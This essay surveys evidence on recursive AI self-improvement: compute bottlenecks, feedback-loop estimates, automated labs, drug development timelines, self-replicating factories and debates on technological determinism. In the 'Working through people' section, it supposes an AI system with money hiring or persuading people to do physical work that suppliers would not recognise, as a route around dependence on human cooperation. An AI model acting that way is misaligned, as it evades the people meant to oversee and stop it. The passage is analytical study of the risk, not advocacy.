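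In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings.

In practice, each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this wait by training a finished model further or by improving the software through which it acts, but they still need to test these changes.

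A minimum length for each round rules out infinite progress but not very fast progress. Suppose each round takes three months, and the software becomes 2 times better in the first round, 4 times better in the second and 16 times better in the third, making it 128 times better after nine months. People would find that just as hard to keep up with as the start of a true singularity, so Ord's correction to the mathematics is little reason to relax.

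### Amdahl's law

Tasks that AI does not speed up can also hold back the loop, as in the earlier example of a researcher whose coding became eight times faster but whose project became only about one and a half times as fast. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the same problem for computers in the 1960s. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

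**overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]**

If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 9 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.009)). Even if that 90% took no time, the project would be only 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% would still take as long as before.

Once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters more than further gains in speed. If AI does 90% of the work, going from 100 times faster to a million times faster raises the overall speed-up only from about 9 to 10. Doing 99% of the work at 100 times the speed would raise it to about 50. A runaway would therefore require AI to keep taking over the tasks that are hardest to automate.

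A group of economists led by Tom Davidson and Basil Halperin has shown that self-improving AI might run away from its makers. Chan and colleagues found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are not automated. Nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If experiments are slow and thinking is fast, researchers could spend more time planning and run fewer experiments. The dispute over compute is largely about how many experiments the extra planning could replace.

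### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI companies use a lot of compute to try out ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If millions of AI systems doing research had to share the same chips for experiments, most of them might have nothing useful to do.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as gas can replace oil for heating. Complements, such as left and right shoes, are not much use without each other. A common formula covers both cases, where *L* is research labour, *K* is compute, and both start at 1:

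**research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and adding labour without compute can raise output only up to a ceiling. That ceiling is 32 times the starting output if ρ is −0.2, 4 times if it is −0.5, and twice if it is −1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a blog post, gives a ceiling of about 30 times for ρ = −0.2, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. A small change in ρ, which nobody has measured well, can therefore turn a dramatic acceleration into a modest one.

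Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are among the best-known researchers who expect compute to be the limit. An Epoch AI article quoted in the blog post argues that if ideas and experiments are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short. It adds that there appears to be no good estimate of how strongly the two depend on each other.

Davidson and his co-author Daniel Eth take the possibility of a runaway on existing chips more seriously. One argument for their view is that compute per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude without a shortage of either compute or researchers becoming a hard limit. If the two were strong complements, such a limit should have appeared long ago.

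In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the question with data from AI companies. If a company can substitute chips for researchers, it should shift its spending strongly toward chips when they become cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. In their main model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so a runaway seemed possible. In an alternative model, which allowed for experiments growing along with the leading AI models, compute and labour were such strong complements that extra research labour would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

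The result therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments nearly as large as the models they hope to improve. If they do, more efficient software would not solve the problem, as Chan and colleagues explain. It reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also lets developers train larger leading models, which then require larger experiments.

There is some evidence that large experiments matter. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports University of Chicago research which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and test. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. A researcher who could run only small experiments might have overlooked it.

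But researchers can already predict much about large models from much smaller ones, and AI systems might get better at this. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. This is plausible but untested, because no leading AI company has had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

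Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case in which labour can always add something but compute contributes about two-thirds of research progress. This divides every estimate of λ/β by three. Even the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, so all the estimates that suggested acceleration now suggest the opposite. They concluded that researchers should run experiments, for example by randomly assigning teams different compute budgets and comparing their results.

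### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in a diagram whose points are quantities, such as software efficiency, the capability of AI models and the rate of new discoveries. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and is labelled with an elasticity, the percentage by which the effect rises when the cause rises by 1%.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more efficient software makes a model 0.8% more capable, and a 1% more capable model increases the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The strength of the loop is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Past discoveries can also directly make new ones easier, and if this second loop has a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.7. Software progress accelerates without more people or chips only if the total is above 1.

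They also describe slower loops that pass through the economy. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. These loops are already operating, and they could speed up progress even if a software-only loop could not.

For the main calculation, they rearrange the condition for software alone into three parts:

**return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1**

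The return to research is again the ratio λ/β. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and set the last part at 6.5, based on how scores have risen with compute. The middle part then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

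To see whether this was happening, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

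Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering does not speed up research by the same amount. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

The average could still hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the gain would average 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, and note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. But that share may have been tiny at first, and it measures compute use rather than discoveries.

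The threshold is just as uncertain. Their paper lists a different estimate by Ho, in which software efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so the engineers' 9% would be enough. The lowest estimate they list for large models is 2.5-fold a year, which raises the threshold to 18%.

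Two of the paper's authors, in a note published by METR, call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore best read as a first estimate. Companies currently publish almost nothing about how much of their research spending goes on running AI models, and the method should become more useful as they publish better figures.

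### Growth spurts

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves one part of the software but not another. If the programs that run calculations on the chips already reach half the hardware's maximum speed, for example, AI can make them at most twice as fast. After that, further progress depends on the parts AI has not learned to improve.

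They also distinguish the narrow skills needed for AI research from the broader ones needed in the rest of the economy. AI systems might become extremely good at tasks that can be checked automatically, such as making code faster, while improving slowly at messier work. AI research could then speed up a great deal with little visible effect outside the laboratories, at least for a time.

Easy gains can run out quickly, as they did in an experiment by METR. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost more at the start, roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but they kept finding them for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run published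 in July 2026, and newer agents may get further before they stall.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, thinks losses of this kind are typical. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is improving AI but expects gains to be lost in each round. He argues that a runaway requires a closed loop, bigger gains in each round than in the last, and no buildup of friction. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

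His main reason is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that scores better on a test can be less useful in practice. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training comes from the last 1% to 3% of performance, particularly from gaining it without making the model worse at something else.

He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four of them, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents could take over the planning, but he expects diminishing returns there too, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People also decide who gets the most expensive compute, and he doubts that companies would let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised.

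These are an experienced researcher's judgments, not measurements. The limit on planning is also probably temporary, if AI systems get better at choosing research questions. The argument about similar solutions is stronger, and corresponds to a low value of λ in the growth model. Lambert expects several years of fast but not explosive progress, which will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

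Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure. A steady rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index is linear in points but exponential in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with software efficiency. If 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, then 14 points a year correspond to a nearly ninefold increase. Lambert could therefore be right that progress will look like a straight line on such an index, even if software efficiency doubles several times a year.

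### Has progress sped up?

Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since late 2024, while AI systems went from writing very little of the code at Anthropic to writing most of it. If AI were already strongly accelerating AI progress, measures of capability should be rising faster and faster. Anthropic's measurements, published in September 2026, also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of its development. A smaller speed-up could still have taken place.

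As with transistors, the steady pace of progress has also required ever greater inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold each year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. AI's help may have offset some of the growing difficulty without visibly speeding up progress.

One measure did speed up. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that this length used to double about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. The change started before agents were doing much AI research, so it probably had other causes, such as new training methods. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to do tasks that take people several months. This projection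 extrapolates from tests, and real research projects are often less clearly defined than test tasks.

A steady curve cannot rule out the early stages of a runaway either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, which grows if each infected person infects more than one other. His "reproduction number" is the research gain that each improvement feeds back into later work, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is just above 1, growth is at first too slow to tell apart from ordinary progress. A company with enough money and chips could also make very rapid progress while the number is just below 1, for reasons that have nothing to do with self-improvement.

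The number also has to cover all the companies together, because they learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to further gains worth 0.7 times the original at the same company and 0.4 times at its rival. Each company would measure only the 0.7 and conclude that its progress was not self-sustaining, but the total is 1.1, so their combined gains would keep growing.

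## Could machines build and maintain what they invent without people?

In late 2026, no machine could build and maintain what it invented without people. AI systems could design drugs and materials, and in some laboratories they also controlled the instruments that tested their designs. But people still installed and repaired the equipment, ran the clinical trials, and built the chips and power stations that AI depends on. How long AI will need people for this work depends mostly on how much physical work it can avoid and how soon robots can do the rest.

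### A drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In 2019, AI software from Insilico Medicine ranked a protein called TNIK as the most promising target for treating IPF, although nobody had studied it for that purpose. Other AI software then designed molecules to block TNIK, which led to rentosertib.

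Even this stage required some physical work. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) explains that chemists had to synthesise and test the most promising designs. The early versions blocked TNIK well but hardly dissolved in water, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. The company's scientists reworked them into the final compound and tested it in mice and rats.

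The dates in the table come from Insilico Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery* and *AI Meets IPF*, and from a 2026 announcement by the company.

| Step | When | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Target, design and animal tests | 2019 to early 2021 | Making compounds and testing them in cells and animals |
| First human dose | November 2021 | Preparing a tiny dose for 8 healthy volunteers |
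| Phase I trial | February to November 2022 | Watching 78 healthy volunteers for side effects |
| Phase IIa trial | June 2023 to August 2024 | Recruiting 71 patients at 22 sites and treating each for 12 weeks |
| Phase III trial | From September 2026 | Recruiting 320 patients at 47 centres and treating each for 52 weeks |
| Approval | 2029 or 2030, if all goes well | Finishing the trial, analysing it and waiting for the regulator |

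The last row relies on an estimate from Zuojun Xu, the trial's lead investigator, who expects three to four years between the start of Phase III and approval. If he is right, the whole process will take ten or eleven years. The first row is only about a seventh of that, so software that produced the perfect molecule on the first day would have saved 18 months at most. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* points out that the 18 months is the industry's own figure and needs caution. Mass use would also need a production line that makes every batch to the same standard.

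Nobody yet knows whether rentosertib works. In the Phase IIa trial, doctors measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose had an average change of +98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), and the 17 on a placebo had an average change of −20.3 (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from those intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to almost 250, so luck could explain it. The measurement is also noisy. Two patients' readings differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment.

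*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the drug also has possible side effects, including rare liver problems. The larger trial should settle whether the benefit is real, but finding out how patients fare after 52 weeks will take at least 52 weeks.

### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory joins software and robots in a loop. The software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the result to pick the next experiment. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes solid compounds out of powders:

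1. Software takes a target from a database of predicted crystals and proposes ingredients and a temperature, based on published recipes for similar compounds.
2. A robot weighs and mixes the powders.
3. A robot arm moves the mixture into a furnace, which bakes it for hours.
4. Another robot grinds up the cooled product and places it in an X-ray machine.
5. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the one the target should produce and estimates how much of the powder is the target.
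6. If the answer is too little, the software tries another recipe.

In 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the data and replied the following year that the lab had probably discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that about two-thirds of the compounds were probably known materials in which the atoms are disordered. For example, the software might predict a crystal in which iron and magnesium atoms alternate in fixed places. If the atoms actually share those places at random, the powder may be a material chemists made decades ago.

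In 2026, *Nature* published a correction that, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. The correction also narrowed "new" to mean new to the platform that supplied the predictions. The amended success rate is 63% (36 of 57 targets), down from 71%.

The A-Lab's robots did most of what their developers claimed, and the lab can run for weeks with little help. The weak point was judging whether the results were new. Programs that only predict materials have the same difficulty. Cheetham and Seshadri examined the crystals predicted by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Juelsholt states in the title of a 2026 paper, listed in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), that another system,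 MatterGen, "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

More recent laboratories have produced stronger results on narrower problems. In July 2025, a group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous flow of liquid. Older versions waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one keeps changing the mixture and measures it every half second, which gives at least ten times as much data.

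In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The goal was to produce a protein more cheaply using the contents of cells instead of living cells. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost was 40% below the previous best. People still handled the supplies, and most of the work concerned a single test protein.

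These projects suit automation because each experiment is small and quick, and an instrument can measure the result. An automated laboratory can run thousands of such experiments at once. It cannot run drug trials this way, because somebody has to find, inform and look after each patient.

### Fewer experiments

AI could also save time by making some experiments unnecessary. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, so better predictions of which ones will succeed would avoid years of wasted work. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI had passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, a higher rate than for other drugs. The pass rate in Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, was about 40%, similar to that of other drugs. Very few of the molecules had reached Phase II, so that rate may change.

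Simulation can also replace some experiments. Insilico says that people absorbed and cleared rentosertib exactly as its earlier modelling had predicted. But no model could have shown that the drug would improve patients' breathing, because nobody understands the disease well enough to write one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts in minutes the shape of a protein, which can take a laboratory months to measure. It could learn to do this because biologists had already measured more than 100,000 protein shapes.

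Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, agrees with Kelly that thinking cannot replace every experiment, even though he expects machines more intelligent than people within ten years. In his essay *2023*, published in 2026, he imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain. He argues that no intelligence, however great, could predict exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years faster than the water would form them. He thinks living cells and economies are similarly hard to predict, so he wants automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments at once. Ball now works for OpenAI, according to *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*.

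His example doesn't fully support his conclusion. An engineer building a bridge on the new planet needs only a site that is unlikely to flood, not a map of every stream. Inventors can often avoid what they cannot predict by choosing designs that work in many conditions. That would reduce the number of experiments, but probably not to zero, because somebody must still test whether the design is as robust as it looks.

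### Can written advice replace practice?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much tacit knowledge matters when AI gives the advice. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory to work on five tasks, from measuring tiny amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. About half, chosen at random, could consult leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

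Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference could also be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

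The models caused some of the failures. They often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials for one of the tasks, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that people learned something from watching the work that they could not get from text. The AI users also found the models less helpful at the end than in the second week.

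The trial used models from mid-2025 and beginners with no teacher. It shows that models that did well on biology tests did not yet turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about what a 2026 model could do with an experienced technician, who already has the skills the beginners lacked.

### What AI systems depend on

The chips that run AI are among the hardest things to make. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with roughly 90,000 employees, manufactures most of the advanced ones. Making a chip takes more than a thousand steps over several months. The finest patterns require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that Zeiss polishes in Germany. AI chips also need specialized fast memory, which comes almost entirely from three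 companies in South Korea and the United States.

Ball uses TSMC's knowledge as an example of what AI cannot find on the internet. Some of what the company knows is secret, and Taiwanese law forbids making it public. More importantly, he argues, some of it exists only in the way its staff work together, and no single employee knows it all. When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it had the money, the machines and its own records, but in July 2023 it postponed production there because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

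This shows that copying a chip factory is slow, even for the company that knows it best. An AI system inside the company might learn some of the unwritten knowledge from the data that production machines record, but it would need access to the factory and probably years of trial and error.

Data centres also need power, cooling and repairs. *Recursive, Until the Power Bill*, a newsletter, predicts that power and heat will limit self-improving AI by 2027, and that lithography will become the limit later, after a memory shortage has eased. This is one writer's opinion, but power stations and grid connections do take longer to build than software takes to write.

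Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about eight times a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of these failures, and only three needed substantial work by people. So a data centre can run largely by itself from one day to the next, but software cannot make spare parts, and without them the number of working chips would steadily fall.

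### Machines that make machines

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that a machine can in principle make a complete copy of itself. His design had three parts and a set of instructions:

- a builder, which can make any machine from a description
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which has the builder make a new machine, has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine

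If the machine is given a description of its own builder, copier and controller, it makes a second machine that can do the same. This works because the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, as biologists later discovered.

Von Neumann assumed that his self-reproducing machine would float among ready-made parts. He admitted that this left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. On Earth somebody has to mine the ore, refine the metals and make the motors and chips.

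A NASA summer study in 1980 designed a factory for the Moon that would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment, dig up lunar soil, extract the materials it needed and build a copy of itself in about a year. The study's main concept was closure, the degree to which a factory can supply what it needs to reproduce. Computer chips were the hardest parts for the factory to make. The designers sketched a chip-making machine but thought sending chips from Earth might be more practical.

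A system of self-copying factories stays dependent on outside supply if it must import even a small share of its parts, because its demand for imports grows as fast as the number of factories. Suppose we start with one factory, and every factory copies itself once a year, using two tonnes of imported chips per copy. After ten years there are 1,024 factories, and the next doubling needs more than 2,000 tonnes of chips.

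In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI and robots to expand industry in three stages. First, AI systems would direct human workers, making factories much more productive. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, microscopic machines would build things almost atom by atom. They think the number of robots and factories could double about once a year with existing physical technology if AI did all the thinking. The world economy takes more than 20 years to double.

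Their estimate is plausible for many kinds of machinery, since a good factory can produce goods worth more than the factory itself within a few years. It is less convincing for the whole economy, because the slowest-growing essential part limits the rest. If production of robot bodies doubled every year but chip production doubled only every three years, then after six years factories could make 64 times as many bodies but only 4 times as many chips to control them. AI systems could respond by designing robots that need fewer chips, or chips that are easier to make, but nobody knows how far they could get. The third stage also depends on technology that nobody has.

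### What robots can do

Since 2001, robots at a factory owned by the Japanese company Fanuc have built other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. This works because every part arrives in a known position and each robot repeats the same movements. People design the line, supply the parts and fix what breaks.

Robots that handle unfamiliar objects and places are much newer. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot using its latest AI model had made espresso drinks for a whole day, and that another had folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. The same month Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported that its robots had worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays in a trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal. The forearm failed most often, and Figure's engineers redesigned it for the next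 version.

Both companies chose which tasks to report, so the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a public competition held in late 2025, is a fairer guide to general ability. It set 50 household tasks in a simulated home, and the winning team reported a score of 26%, including credit for partly completed tasks. Robots had probably improved by late 2026, but maintaining a chip factory would still be far harder than making coffee. Repairs rarely involve the same problem twice, and a mistake can ruin equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

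Forecasts of superhuman AI tend to be least detailed about whether machines could build and maintain what they invent without people. Genewein and colleagues write that AI's means of acting on the physical world will matter greatly, but leave predictions about robots out of their report.

### Working through people

AI systems would not need robots if they could get people to do the physical work. Insilico's software already relies on chemists, and Davidson and Hadshar's first stage requires no robots. An AI system with money could hire experts, so the poor results of Hong's novices would not be much of an obstacle. A reader commenting on *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, doubts that a very clever, hard-working system could do everything, but thinks it clearly could persuade people.

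As long as machines depend on human workers, as Butler's did, those workers can stop working. But people can refuse only if they realise what they are helping to build. Like the loggers in Read's story of the pencil, most suppliers of a robot factory would see an ordinary order for steel, motors or cable, with no reason to turn it down.

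## Who decides whether an invention changes society?

Many people together decide whether an invention changes society. Customers buy a product or ignore it, managers reorganise work around it, and officials allow or forbid it, producing a result that none of them planned. Historians and philosophers have long argued about how much control this leaves people. An AI system's inventions would have to go through the same process, and the profits would legally belong to someone other than the AI.

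### Does technology drive society?

Technological determinism is the view that a society's technology determines how its members live, work and govern themselves. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith (1994) traces the modern debate to this remark.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took the idea further in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean every method people use to get results as efficiently as possible, in offices and armies as well as factories. Once a more efficient method exists, a firm that refuses it loses to competitors that adopt it. Ellul concluded that technique had become autonomous, developing by its own logic regardless of what people wanted.

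The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this belief in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that large technical systems work only under certain conditions, and that people gradually change their institutions and even their goals to meet those conditions. He called this "reverse adaptation". A city that has built its suburbs around the car, for example, must keep providing roads, and its planners may come to treat smooth traffic as an aim in itself. Winner did not think that machines had a will. Kelly goes further, calling the whole interconnected mass of technology the "technium" and writing that it has wants, in the loose sense in which a plant wants light.

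If Ellul is right, it matters little whether an inventor is human, because human inventors never steered technology, and competition would push firms to adopt a machine's designs just as it pushes them to adopt an engineer's. But competition does not always determine which technologies a country uses. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while France kept its own, although both countries had access to the same science and similar engineers.

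Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker put forward the best-known opposing view, the social construction of technology, in a 1984 paper that used the bicycle as its example. On the usual bicycle of the 1870s, the rider sat above a huge front wheel. Young sportsmen liked it because it was fast and daring, but many women and older men thought it too dangerous to ride. Air-filled tyres were introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, mocked them until riders using them started winning races. The low bicycle with two similar wheels then suited both the sportsmen and the people who had found the older design too dangerous. Pinch and Bijker dated its invention to the whole period from 1879 to 1898, because the design depended on which riders manufacturers listened to.

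Electric power also took different forms in different places. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who showed that engineers could build several kinds of power system from the same scientific discoveries, and that social conditions influenced which kind a country got.

The engineer Edward Lee, in *Are We Losing Control?*, gives designers an even smaller role. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that boatbuilders in Brittany copy the boats that come home, so designs survive only if they withstand the sea. Lee thinks that software engineers likewise supply variations, while users and their culture do much of the selecting. He concludes that people never had control of technology, though they can nudge it.

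In Lee's view, an AI inventor would take over producing variations, and people would still select among them. It could design a thousand bicycles, but riders would choose which ones to use. This division is reassuring only while people do the choosing, and AI systems would do part of it if they also compared suppliers, placed orders and wrote reviews.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Heilbroner (1967) took a middle position that he called "soft determinism". He thought that technology develops in a rough order, since nobody could build a useful steam engine until metalworkers could cast accurate cylinders. It also shapes work, because a steam-driven factory needs workers who keep its hours and managers who supervise them. But it does not determine who rules, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same machines as capitalist countries.

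Heilbroner also described how society influences technology. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England but succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government supported the method. He thought technology feels like an outside force mainly in societies that leave its spread to the market and have weak public control over it. He expected the computer to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but could not say whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar.

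This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. It implies that if AI systems invented things faster, society would face more pressure to change, but laws and institutions would still influence who benefited.

### Why electricity took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. By 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

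In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. According to History News Network's account of David's argument, owners built the factory on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. The first owners to buy an electric motor often put it where the engine had been and kept the belts, so they saved some fuel but gained little else.

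The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But they needed new buildings and differently trained workers, and they had to find good layouts by trial and error. An owner whose steam-powered factory still made money had little reason to tear it down. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the surge to this new kind of factory.

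Some economists objected that electrification and computerisation have little in common. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the comparison with further evidence. The objection does have some force for AI, because an AI system can help a firm redesign its own procedures, whereas a motor could not help plan the building it went into.

Delays of this length used to be normal. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated, from data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though newer technologies arrived sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting technologies had shrunk, but the gap in how intensively they used them had widened.

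### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the strongest current case that AI will follow this pattern. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects its largest effects to take decades. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages:

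1. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the product.
4. In adaptation, organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of it.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first does not speed up the fourth. Their example of the gap between a method and a useful product is a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

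The essay "AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes access to AI from how much people use it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The newsletter named after the essay later made the same distinction, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". It reported that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

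Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects, because AI's benefits and harms come from using it. They do not claim that AI will stop improving.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* barely discussed recursive self-improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, replied that better software cannot remove obstacles outside it. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the harm caused by the delay is well known. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds.

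Another critic agreed with them about the economy but not about the dangers, and wanted governments to restrict which models companies can release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) answers that such measures have serious drawbacks and that governments should first invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. This reply is weaker than the one about the economy, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a computer does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise itself.

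The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because we would also see a slow start if something unprecedented were on its way. In the July conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

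### What the 2026 numbers show

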